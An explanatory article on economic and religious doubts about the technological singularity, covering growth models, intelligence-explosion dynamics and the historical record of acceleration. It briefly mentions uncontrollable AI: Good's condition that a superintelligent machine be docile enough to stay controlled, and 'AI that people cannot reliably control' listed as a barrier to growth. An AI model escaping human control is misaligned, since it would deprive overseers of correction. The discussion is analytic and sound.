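# Economic and religious scepticism about the technological singularity

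## What is the technological singularity, and on what two grounds is it doubted?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which accelerating technical progress, usually through machines more intelligent than people, would change human life so much that present experience would be a poor guide to it. Most of those who expect it place it before the middle of the twenty-first century. Economists and critics of growth doubt that production can speed up as the idea requires, or even keep growing. Philosophers and scholars of religion question whether the belief is a scientific hypothesis or an old hope of eternal life expressed in new terms.

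### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a technological singularity is older than the term. In 1904 the American writer Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration for history, measuring progress by the coal a society consumes, and in 1909 he drew history as a curve climbing towards a vertical line. In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of essays for and against the idea, Eden, Moor and colleagues say Adams was probably the first writer to describe a technological singularity. His formulae put it at about 2025.

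The word "singularity" goes back to *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician by his friend and colleague Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the accompanying changes in human life, which seemed to be leading up to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own, but it is Ulam's one-sentence summary of the conversation. Ulam does not record which of the two men chose the word, and he does not mention intelligent machines.

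In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

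Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two strands in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. He used "singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which nobody now living could predict events. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In a passage that Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes, he called it "a future period" of extremely rapid technological change. He expected it around 2045. His evidence was a set of trend curves, mainly for computing, which he extended into the future.

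The term had several meanings by the time critics took it up. A 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a body founded to study self-improving AI, sorted them into three schools and argued that their strong forms tend to contradict one another. For example, if forecasters can extend smooth curves of progress to 2045, it is hard to also claim that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds. The strong form of the third school, the intelligence explosion, requires each improvement in intelligence to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Below that threshold, the process dies away.

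### Three components and two scenarios

In the 2012 volume, the computer scientist Amnon Eden and his co-editors named acceleration and discontinuity as the two features that accounts of the singularity share. Eden (2016) added superintelligence in *The Singularity Controversy*, which he and his colleagues had earlier taken to be implied.

Acceleration means that some quantity grows faster and faster, but authors disagree about which quantity. Kurzweil uses computations per second per dollar, and others use the growth rate of the economy. In 1970 the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler pointed to the total output of advanced societies, which they said was doubling every 15 years, with the doubling times shrinking. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, gives a definition of the hypothesis that requires a named quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a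 claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The choice of quantity matters because computing power can grow enormously while output per person barely changes.

Discontinuity means a turning point. This component draws more on black holes than on mathematics. At the centre of a black hole, quantities such as density become infinite or meaningless, and around it lies an event horizon past which an outside observer can see nothing. Estimates of how long the turning point lasts run from a few hours to decades. Some people now use the word "singularity" almost without this component. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, but he described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

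Superintelligence, finally, refers to minds so far above the human level that an IQ score would no longer say anything useful about them.

These components fit two different futures. In one, software becomes more intelligent than people, and the usual worry is that it will be indifferent to them. In the other, people become superintelligent by enhancing their brains or merging with machines, and they overcome disease, ageing and death. Some versions involve uploading, which means copying the structure of a person's brain into software that is supposed to continue that person. Eden calls the first future AI and the second IA, for intelligence amplification, and blames much of the confusion in the debate on people who mix them up. The distinction also helps to sort the criticism, since objections about immortality apply mainly to IA, while economists mostly discuss machines that do human work.

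### The shapes of growth

Economists measure growth as the percentage by which output rises in a year. At a steady annual rate $g$, output doubles every $\ln 2/\ln(1+g)$ years. At 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years and rises about sevenfold in a century. "Explosive growth" means that world output grows about ten times as fast as in recent decades, or roughly 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles in a little over two and a half years and rises sevenfold in about seven and a half years. An "economic singularity" is a sharp and lasting acceleration of growth caused by information technology. The economist William Nordhaus sets the threshold at 20% a year.

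Growth of total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more workers and more equipment do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital has a weight of one third in production and labour two thirds. The extra inputs account for 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 percentage points, and the remaining point is growth of total factor productivity. Economists use it as a rough measure of technical progress, but because it is a remainder, it also includes the effects of better organisation and every error in measuring the other quantities.

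Whether growth can run away depends on what happens to the growth rate as output $Y$ rises. Under exponential growth the rate stays the same:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = gY$$

At a constant growth rate, whether 2% or 30% a year, output eventually exceeds any given level but is finite at every date.

Now let the growth rate itself rise with output:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1+b}, \qquad b > 0$$

This equation has a finite-time singularity, meaning that its solution becomes infinite at a definite date. If growth starts at 2% a year, that date is $50/b$ years away. With $b = 1$, output doubles in the first 25 years, again in the next 12.5, and again in the next 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. A smaller $b$ postpones the date (to 500 years for $b = 0.1$) but does not remove it. Sandberg (2009) reviewed such models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and similarly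 found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. The equation can describe a real acceleration for a while even if it fails before output becomes infinite. A jump from 2% to a steady 30% annual growth would also be an economic singularity, although it would not follow this equation.

The third shape is the logistic curve, which has a ceiling $M$:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = gY\left(1 - \frac{Y}{M}\right)$$

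When output is at 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of the rate $g$, and the curve is indistinguishable from an exponential one. The growth rate falls to 90% of $g$ when output reaches 10% of the ceiling, and to 50% of $g$ at the halfway point. Growth seems to accelerate for so long because the yearly additions keep getting bigger until halfway, even though the percentage rate falls from the start. Theodore Modis, a futurist and one of the sceptics in the 2012 volume, argues that technologies follow such curves and that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part for the whole curve. Sandberg's list of definitions includes both infinite progress in finite time and logistic growth, so a reader can't tell from the word "singularity" alone which curve an author expects.

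### How far one input can replace another

Even if machines become extremely productive, total output depends on how well they can stand in for whatever remains scarce. Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms raise their use of it relative to the other by about $\sigma$ per cent. The standard formula for two inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ with equal weights and a constant elasticity is

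$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X_1^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The example starts with one unit of each input, which gives one unit of output. $X_1$ then grows while $X_2$ stays fixed. $X_1$ could be work that machines do, and $X_2$ could be work that only people can do.

| Amount of $X_1$ | Output at $\sigma = 0.5$ | Output at $\sigma = 2$ |
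|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | about 2,550 |
| infinite | 2 | infinite |

Output has a limit if the elasticity is below one. At 0.5, for example, an infinite supply of machine work at most doubles output. At an elasticity of one or more, output has no limit, but it grows faster when the elasticity is higher. When $X_1$ reaches 100, output is 10 at an elasticity of one and 30 at an elasticity of 2.

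The gains can still be large when the elasticity is below one. The ceiling in this example is $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, which is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 but 512 at an elasticity of 0.9. Much of the economic dispute is about the values of such numbers and whether the scarce input stays fixed.

### Two families of doubt

Eden and colleagues reconstruct the case for a singularity as an "Argument from Acceleration". In their reconstruction, technical progress has long been accelerating, and there are good reasons to think it will continue to do so for at least several more decades. If it does, the results will transform bodies, minds, societies and economies, so such a transformation is likely.

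Economic sceptics mainly doubt that acceleration will continue, and they fall into two camps that otherwise agree on little. Mainstream economists generally expect output to go on growing and AI to help, but they doubt that the growth rate will rise many times over. Ecological critics doubt that growth can go on even at its present rate. Their best-known text, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), used a computer model of the world to argue that humanity was heading for economic and ecological collapse. An economy that grows by 2% a year for two centuries ends up about fifty times as large, which is too slow for a singularity but still enough to alarm ecological critics.

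The religious doubt is that belief in the singularity resembles religious belief. Journalists usually express it as the gibe "rapture of the nerds". In *Singularity Hypotheses*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot gave the doubt a more exact target, which she called "technological supernaturalism", the belief that godlike machines will give people immortality as software. In the same volume, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared belief in the singularity to fideism, which means holding a belief on faith, without support from argument or evidence.

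Both essays appear in the volume's fourth part, "Skepticism". That part's other four chapters include a report by a panel of AI researchers who doubted an intelligence explosion, and Modis's essay on logistic curves. In the other two, Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argue that the pace of change is already slowing, and the physicist Eric Chaisson presents a theory of cosmic evolution that accepts acceleration but sees no special break in it. The editors printed at least one reply after each chapter, and Vinge and Kurzweil are among the respondents. Eden later complained that ridicule had made a legitimate debate look illegitimate. The economists in the book, Robin Hanson and James Miller, write in its earlier parts, and most of the economic criticism developed elsewhere.

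The two doubts are logically independent. World output could grow by 30% a year because machines had taken over most work, even if nobody lived on as software, and whatever the religious background of the people who predicted it. Growth could also stay at 2% forever, which would make the belief in a singularity mistaken but would not make it religious. Productivity figures cannot show whether a copy of a brain would be the same person, and the likeness between Kurzweil's hopes and Christian doctrine is not evidence about the elasticity of substitution.

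## How could economic growth run away in theory?

The economic case for runaway growth rests on changing one assumption in the models economists use to explain steady growth. Today an economy can use its output to make more machines but not more people. If machines could do people's work, making more of them would also add to the supply of labour, and in many standard models growth would then speed up.

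### Why standard models give steady growth

A common model of production combines capital $K$ (machines, buildings and other equipment), labour $L$ and the level of technology $A$:

$$Y = A K^{0.3} L^{0.7}$$

Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because $2^{0.3}$ is about 1.23. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrates these diminishing returns with laptops. Extra laptops help people at work for a while, but eventually nobody is left to use the next one.

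More saving does not solve the problem. Suppose people invest a fifth of output in new capital every year. When the capital stock doubles, investment rises by 23%, but twice as much equipment wears out. Eventually all investment goes into replacing old equipment, and from then on output per person rises only if technology improves. In most of the forecasts to 2100 that Davidson examined, growth is steady because the forecasters assumed that technology would improve at a constant rate and took the number of workers from population projections.

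Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of that input. Capital is accumulable. Labour probably was too for much of history, when more food meant more people, but since about 1880 people in developed countries have had fewer children as they grew richer.

### When machines can do the work

If a machine can do any job a person can do, output can be used to buy more of both inputs in the equation, and doubling both doubles output. Investment then keeps up with the equipment that wears out, so growth can continue even if technology does not improve.

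The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, machines at first raise wages, because they make the remaining human work more valuable. Once machines are cheap enough to take over most jobs, wages can fall while the economy's growth rate rises tenfold or more.

How fast such an economy grows depends on the share of output it invests, $s$, and the cost of a machine worker in dollars, $c$. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, fitted the model to American data and found an annual growth rate of roughly

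$$g \approx 1262 \, s \, c^{-0.7}$$

Combining an estimate that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second with the chip prices of the time gives a cost of about \$15,000 per machine worker. If the economy invests 20% of output, growth is 30% a year, even without technical progress. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computation, the high end of the estimates used, the cost is \$150,000 and growth is only 6%.

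The calculation treats wear and tear as negligible, although its chip price is based on a three-year working life. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year, the economy has to invest 40% of output to grow at 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu say some East Asian countries have invested that much. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies and the effect of huge demand on chip prices. However, growth could also be faster than calculated, because computing power per dollar has been doubling about every two and a half years.

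A less obvious difficulty is that machine workers do not consume what they produce. A country with twice as many people can double its output by making twice as much of the same things. If the added workers are machines, the extra output has to raise what each person consumes, which may be harder without new products. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this objection, but reply that existing products still leave a lot of room for growth, since giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply a country's output many times over.

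Growth in this model is fast but steady. For growth that keeps accelerating, technology has to respond to output too.

### How research turns into growth

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer pointed out that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it. A machine can stand in only one factory, but every factory can use the same design for a solar panel. Doubling all factories and workers therefore doubles output even without new ideas, and doubling technology as well more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

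New ideas come from research, and the usual equation for their production is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\varphi}$$

Here $R$ is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is their productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most one, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\varphi$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock of ideas grows.

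In Romer's version, $\lambda$ is one and $\varphi$ is zero, so technology grows at the rate $\delta R$. A constant number of researchers then produces a constant growth rate forever, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. This does not fit the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially while output per person in the leading economies kept growing at about the same rate.

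Charles Jones corrected the model in 1995 by making $\varphi$ positive. For technology to grow at a constant rate, research effort must then rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. If research effort grows at rate $n$, technology grows at

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\, n = r\,n$$

The ratio $r$ is the returns to research, or how many times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With $r = 0.5$, the number of researchers has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing by 2%. If the number of researchers stops growing, technical progress slows towards zero. Davidson thinks such models are about 75% likely to explain recent steady growth. Because population growth is slowing, he expects economic growth to slow unless AI changes the situation.

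### When research pays for more research

Jones's correction counts against a singularity as long as researchers are human. Machine researchers change the result, and can do so through either software or the whole economy.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the software route. Let $A$ now stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that a fixed stock of computers $C$ does the work of $R = CA$ researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

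$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\varphi}$$

Every doubling of efficiency also doubles the research staff. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\varphi$, so that $r$ is above one, the larger staff more than makes up for the harder problems and progress accelerates. If $r$ is below one, progress slows even though machines do all the research. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, used the same reasoning in 1985, as did Davidson and colleagues in a 2026 model.

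On the economy-wide route, output pays for more computers, robots and factories as well as for research. Erdil and Besiroglu write $d$ for the returns to scale on everything physical that output can buy, so that 1% more of all of it raises output by $d$ per cent. If output grows by 1%, the economy can afford 1% more research, which eventually raises technology by $r$ per cent, and 1% more physical inputs, which raise output by another $d$ per cent. Growth therefore accelerates if

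$$r + d > 1$$

Whether the condition is met depends heavily on whether people or machines do the work. When people do it, capital is the only physical input that output can buy, and $d$ is about 0.3. For $r$, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the American economy. Even if output could buy research freely, $d + r$ would be only 0.62. With machine labour, $d$ rises to about one and the sum to 1.32. An explosion confined to software would die out at the same value of $r$. The economy-wide route can therefore work with a much lower $r$, but it also requires people or robots to build a great many physical things.

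### The date at which the equation blows up

The growth equation from the previous section, now applied to technology, is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{1+b}$$

On the software route, $b$ equals $\lambda - \varphi$. The growth rate is $g = kA^{b}$, so it rises by about $b$ per cent whenever $A$ rises by 1%. Since $A$ itself grows at rate $g$, the growth rate changes by $dg/dt = bg^2$. That means $1/g$ falls by $b$ every year:

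$$\frac{1}{g(t)} = \frac{1}{g_0} - bt$$

The right-hand side reaches zero, and growth becomes infinite, after

$$t^* = \frac{1}{b\,g_0} \text{ years}$$

Starting from 2% a year, the results are as follows.

| $b$ | Growth after 40 years | Growth reaches 30% | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | after 47 years | after 50 years |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | after 93 years | after 100 years |
| 0 | 2% | never | never |
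| −0.5 | 1.4% | never | never |

Most of the acceleration comes at the end. With $b = 1$, growth takes 25 years to rise from 2% to 4%, and it exceeds 30% only in about the last three years before the blow-up. For several decades, runaway growth would therefore be hard to tell apart from steady growth.

The date also depends on the starting rate, which is why people who expect an explosion in software talk about years rather than decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI model of a given quality falls by a factor of three each year. At that starting rate, with $b = 0.5$, the blow-up comes in less than two years. But that period would begin only once machines did the research, and $b$ would have to be positive.

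Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He takes the blow-up date to mean that the equation must stop holding before then, because of something it leaves out, such as a physical limit. If the limit is a million times the starting level, an accelerating curve could still be accurate for most of the way up.

Ord also shows that a true singularity is harder to reach than the equation suggests. In the equation, improvement is continuous, but an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can begin work. Infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero fast enough. Solomonoff's example, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster, meets this condition. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third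 six months, and the whole infinite series four years.

Suppose instead that no round can take less than six weeks, because factories need that long to make new chips. The rounds reach that length after four halvings. From then on, speed doubles about every six weeks, increasing more than 250-fold in a year, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite. Growth can still accelerate if each round brings a bigger improvement than the last. Ord concludes that such feedback normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity.

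### The assumptions that carry the result

The most important assumption is that machines can replace people almost everywhere. Davidson finds that in many models, explosive growth requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be above one. He thinks it would take AI that quickly automates a very wide range of tasks in production, research and the adoption of new technology. A machine that is very good at mathematics but cannot run a laboratory or build a power station does not meet that condition.

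Erdil and Besiroglu argue that incomplete automation could be enough to produce runaway growth for a while. In their example, machines take over 90% of tasks and can do practically unlimited amounts of them, while people move to the remaining 10%. Even with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. This gain happens only once, so its effect on the growth rate depends on how long it takes. Over ten years it amounts to growth of 58% a year, and over thirty years, 17%. They consider this their weakest argument, partly because nobody knows what share of tasks would remain, and partly because unlimited machine work is a generous assumption. They estimate that all the computers in the world at the time of writing could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

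The value of $d$ also matters a lot, and it is close to one only if land, energy and materials can expand along with machines. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that the world's built-up area could grow about a hundredfold. At 30% annual growth and with no gains in efficiency, the economy would reach the limit on land in 18 years and the limit on energy in 26, so these limits allow explosive growth but not for long.

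The machines also have to multiply quickly in practice. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for decades and by about 15% in its best years, mostly by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow twice as fast as China did in its best years.

### How likely the proponents think it is

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed these models in 2020 in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. In many of the models they cover, growth speeds up because capital replaces labour more easily. They also discuss changes in how research works and in how much people save. Saving could rise, for instance, if AI shifted income towards owners of capital, who tend to save more.

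Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He based this on a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would be developed in time, and a more than one-in-three chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow. He concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth, which is a much weaker claim than predicting it.

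MacAskill and Moorhouse are more confident. They write that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the two totals are similar, combined research effort would grow much faster, and they think a century of technical progress would then probably take less than a decade. Compressing a century of 2% growth into ten years gives about 22% a year, which is above Nordhaus's threshold but below explosive growth. They also treat thinking as the main input to research, though they concede that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

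Erdil and Besiroglu, both then at the research organisation Epoch AI, gave the most detailed assessment. They judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth.

| Chance of preventing explosive growth | Objections |
|---|---|
| 10–33% | regulation; scarce inputs such as land and energy; slow automation; AI that people cannot reliably control; growth that official statistics miss |
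| 1–10% | research harder than expected; people's preference for human work; the record of earlier technologies; fundamental physical limits |

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, singles out three of these as the strongest: regulation, the possibility that automation takes a century or more, and the difficulty of making AI do what its users intend.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not (33–66%) if AI able to do most or all human tasks arrives this century. They call any figure below 20% unreasonably low. In their introduction, they also give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen, but say they do not argue for this stronger claim in the paper. They warn that all the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

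The overall figure is higher than the separate judgements would imply. If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeded would be between 9% and 57%, or about 24% if every probability lay in the middle of its range. Erdil and Besiroglu reject that calculation because they expect the objections to succeed or fail together. If machine intelligence is very good at solving problems, it would help get around many bottlenecks at once, and the profits from using it would make regulation harder to sustain.

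## Does the long record of acceleration point to a singularity?

Some people who expect a singularity argue from history rather than growth theory. World population and output have grown faster and faster over most of the past ten thousand years, and curves that closely fit this record become infinite in the twenty-first century.

### The population formula of 1960

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* whose title set doomsday for Friday, 13 November 2026. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows the growth of a population, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different. Since people can communicate and work together against nature, a larger human population might grow faster. This leads to the accelerating growth equation from the previous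 section, with an exponent $b$ of about one. Its solution for the population $N$ in year $t$ is

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

They fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The typical error was about 7%, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
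|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades, von Foerster's formula slightly underestimated world population. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the real population was still above the formula's figure in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and the date when it predicts an infinite population. The formula's figures then quickly rose above the real ones. For the start of 2026 it gives about 205 billion people, some 25 times the real number. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster never expected the population to become infinite. He wanted to draw attention to population growth, and the paper that presented the formula proposed limiting the average family to slightly more than two children.

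The demographic transition, the change from high to low death and birth rates as countries develop, broke the trend. Death rates usually fall first, which speeds up population growth, and birth rates follow. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, dates the peak of world population growth to 1968, at 2.1% a year, and says the rate has since halved. To stay on the curve, growth would have had to reach 14% a year by 2020. No human birth rate could produce that, so the trend would have broken even if families had stayed large. Machines do not face this limit, which is one reason the formula's failure did not end the argument from history.

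### Why more people once meant faster growth

The 1960 paper offered little explanation of how a larger population speeds up its own growth. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one. In his simplest model, output depends on technology $A$ and population $P$, while the amount of land is fixed:

$$Y = AP^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 1$$

Output per head is then $AP^{\alpha-1}$, which falls as the land fills up. Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows until output per head returns to subsistence level. Better technology therefore increases the population without making people richer. If $\alpha$ is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.

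Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the invention. With twice as many people, technology improves twice as fast. If $\gamma$ is the contribution of each person to the growth rate of technology, population grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\alpha}P$$

Growth is proportional to the size of the population, as in von Foerster's formula. The feedback also resembles that in models of machine researchers, but with people instead of machines.

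Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Average growth was 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600, and 2% in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When Kremer gave more weight to the longer periods, that share fell to 62%. He acknowledges that fluctuations at the end of the record drive the unweighted fit.

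Kremer's most original evidence compares separate regions rather than one population over time. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people mean more inventions, the largest region should have advanced most by the time Europeans restored contact around 1500. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, the Americas ahead of Australia, and Australia ahead of Tasmania, whose people lacked boomerangs and fire-making. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates a 1 in 24 probability that the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance. The result supports his mechanism, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size.

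The model can also account for the end of the acceleration. In a more general version, population takes time to catch up with technology, so income per head rises. Once people are rich enough to choose smaller families, population growth slows. Kremer argues that population growth since 1970 has been below the old trend because of higher incomes, not wars or epidemics.

### From population to output

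After the demographic transition, population is a poor measure of economic growth, so later researchers used world output instead. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided two million years of history into three periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | Becomes the main source of output |
|---|---|---|
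| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 250, and industry by about 140. If another transition brought a similar jump, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's estimates of when this might happen vary widely. If each mode of growth produces a similar total increase before the next begins, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives dates between 2067 and 2120. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) says the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

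The forecast extrapolates from very few transitions, and the industrial mode has not yet reached the speed in the table. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years. He attributed the gap to a slow transition that was still under way. But output then took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, so growth moved further from the predicted rate.

Hanson also fitted a single accelerating curve to the same data. It became infinite in 2004, and its average error was 10%, compared with 1.7% for his three modes. Roodman revived the single curve in a model where the growth rate rises with output, but random shocks such as plagues and wars can push output off its path, with effects that carry over into later years. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and simulated thousands of possible futures. Output became infinite in 2047 in the median case, with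 a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it would never become infinite was negligible.

An explosion in 2047 would require faster growth than the world has had. Roodman estimates $b$ at about 0.55. With that value and no random shocks, the blow-up formula from the previous section requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. A doubling in 19 years amounts to only 3.7% a year. At that starting rate, the formula gives a date of about 2070.

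Roodman found the same weakness when he tested his model. For each date in the record, he fitted the model only to earlier data and compared its forecast with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while the four most recent values, all since 1990, were unusually low. If the model described history correctly, such errors would be scattered evenly. He concludes that the nineteenth century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history implies.

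Like Ord, Roodman does not take the infinity literally. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up to his model, output exploded and then collapsed. He reads the result as evidence that the world economy is unstable, and thinks AI is the most plausible route to another explosion. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still gives 2047 as the median date, which he presents as a check on conventional forecasts that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Johansen and Sornette got a similar date, 2052 with a margin of ten years, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They also interpret it as a change to a different kind of growth.

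### How much of the record is guesswork?

No records of output exist for most of history. The economist Brad DeLong, whose series Hanson used, estimated early output from population by assuming that living standards changed little. Roodman's series starts with four million people in 10,000 BC, each producing \$400 a year. The fits to output before about 1800 therefore largely repeat the fits to population and add little independent support.

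The population figures are weak too. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. In a paper on Equitable Growth's site, DeLong warns that the similarity between several published series does not make the estimates correct.

Changing one uncertain population estimate can eliminate centuries of apparent acceleration. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth averages 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.061% in the second. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million, the growth rate instead falls slightly, from 0.042% to 0.034%. An error of that size is quite possible for a time when only a few empires counted their people.

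Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that a single jump explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on the essay, accepts that the figures for AD 1 are too poor to settle the matter. He still prefers continuous acceleration, because growth kept speeding up after 1500, when the data are better. He also objects that a model with several jumps has more adjustable numbers, so it fits almost any record more easily.

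In his comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argues that Garfinkel tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel asked whether growth was proportional to output ($b = 1$), but any $b$ above zero leads to infinite output if the trend continues. Roodman concedes that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that those episodes may all be in the past.

The recent data are far better, and they count against the trend. If output follows an accelerating curve with $b = 1$, one divided by output falls in a straight line towards zero. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years*, finds such a line from AD 1000 to about 1955. After that the line bends away from zero, and growth becomes roughly exponential. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the end of the accelerating period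 later, in 1973. Either way, the acceleration stopped at least half a century ago. According to *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015), world growth fell from about 3.2% a year in 1980 to 2.7% in 2014.

Davidson argues that a link between output and population drove the long acceleration, and that the demographic transition caused the modern slowdown by breaking it. In the richest countries, output per head has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. If AI restored the link, acceleration could resume. On this account, history supports the mechanism but doesn't show when acceleration might resume, because that depends on when machines can replace people.

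### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's argument is about technology more than output. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technical progress is exponential because each advance provides better tools for making the next, and that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he regards this trend as proof that a singularity is inevitable. His method for dating it is cruder. According to The Technium, a blog by the writer Kevin Kelly, he compared the processing power of neurons with that of transistors and worked out when computers would overtake human brains.

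Kurzweil sometimes describes progress as faster than exponential. Bess, in *Appendix L*, cites his claim that at the rate of progress in 2000, all the advances of the twentieth century would have taken 20 years. The world would make that much progress again in the 14 years after 2000, and again in the next seven. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many would fit into 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Exponential growth never becomes infinite in a finite time, so an exponential trend in computing cannot establish the halving pattern.

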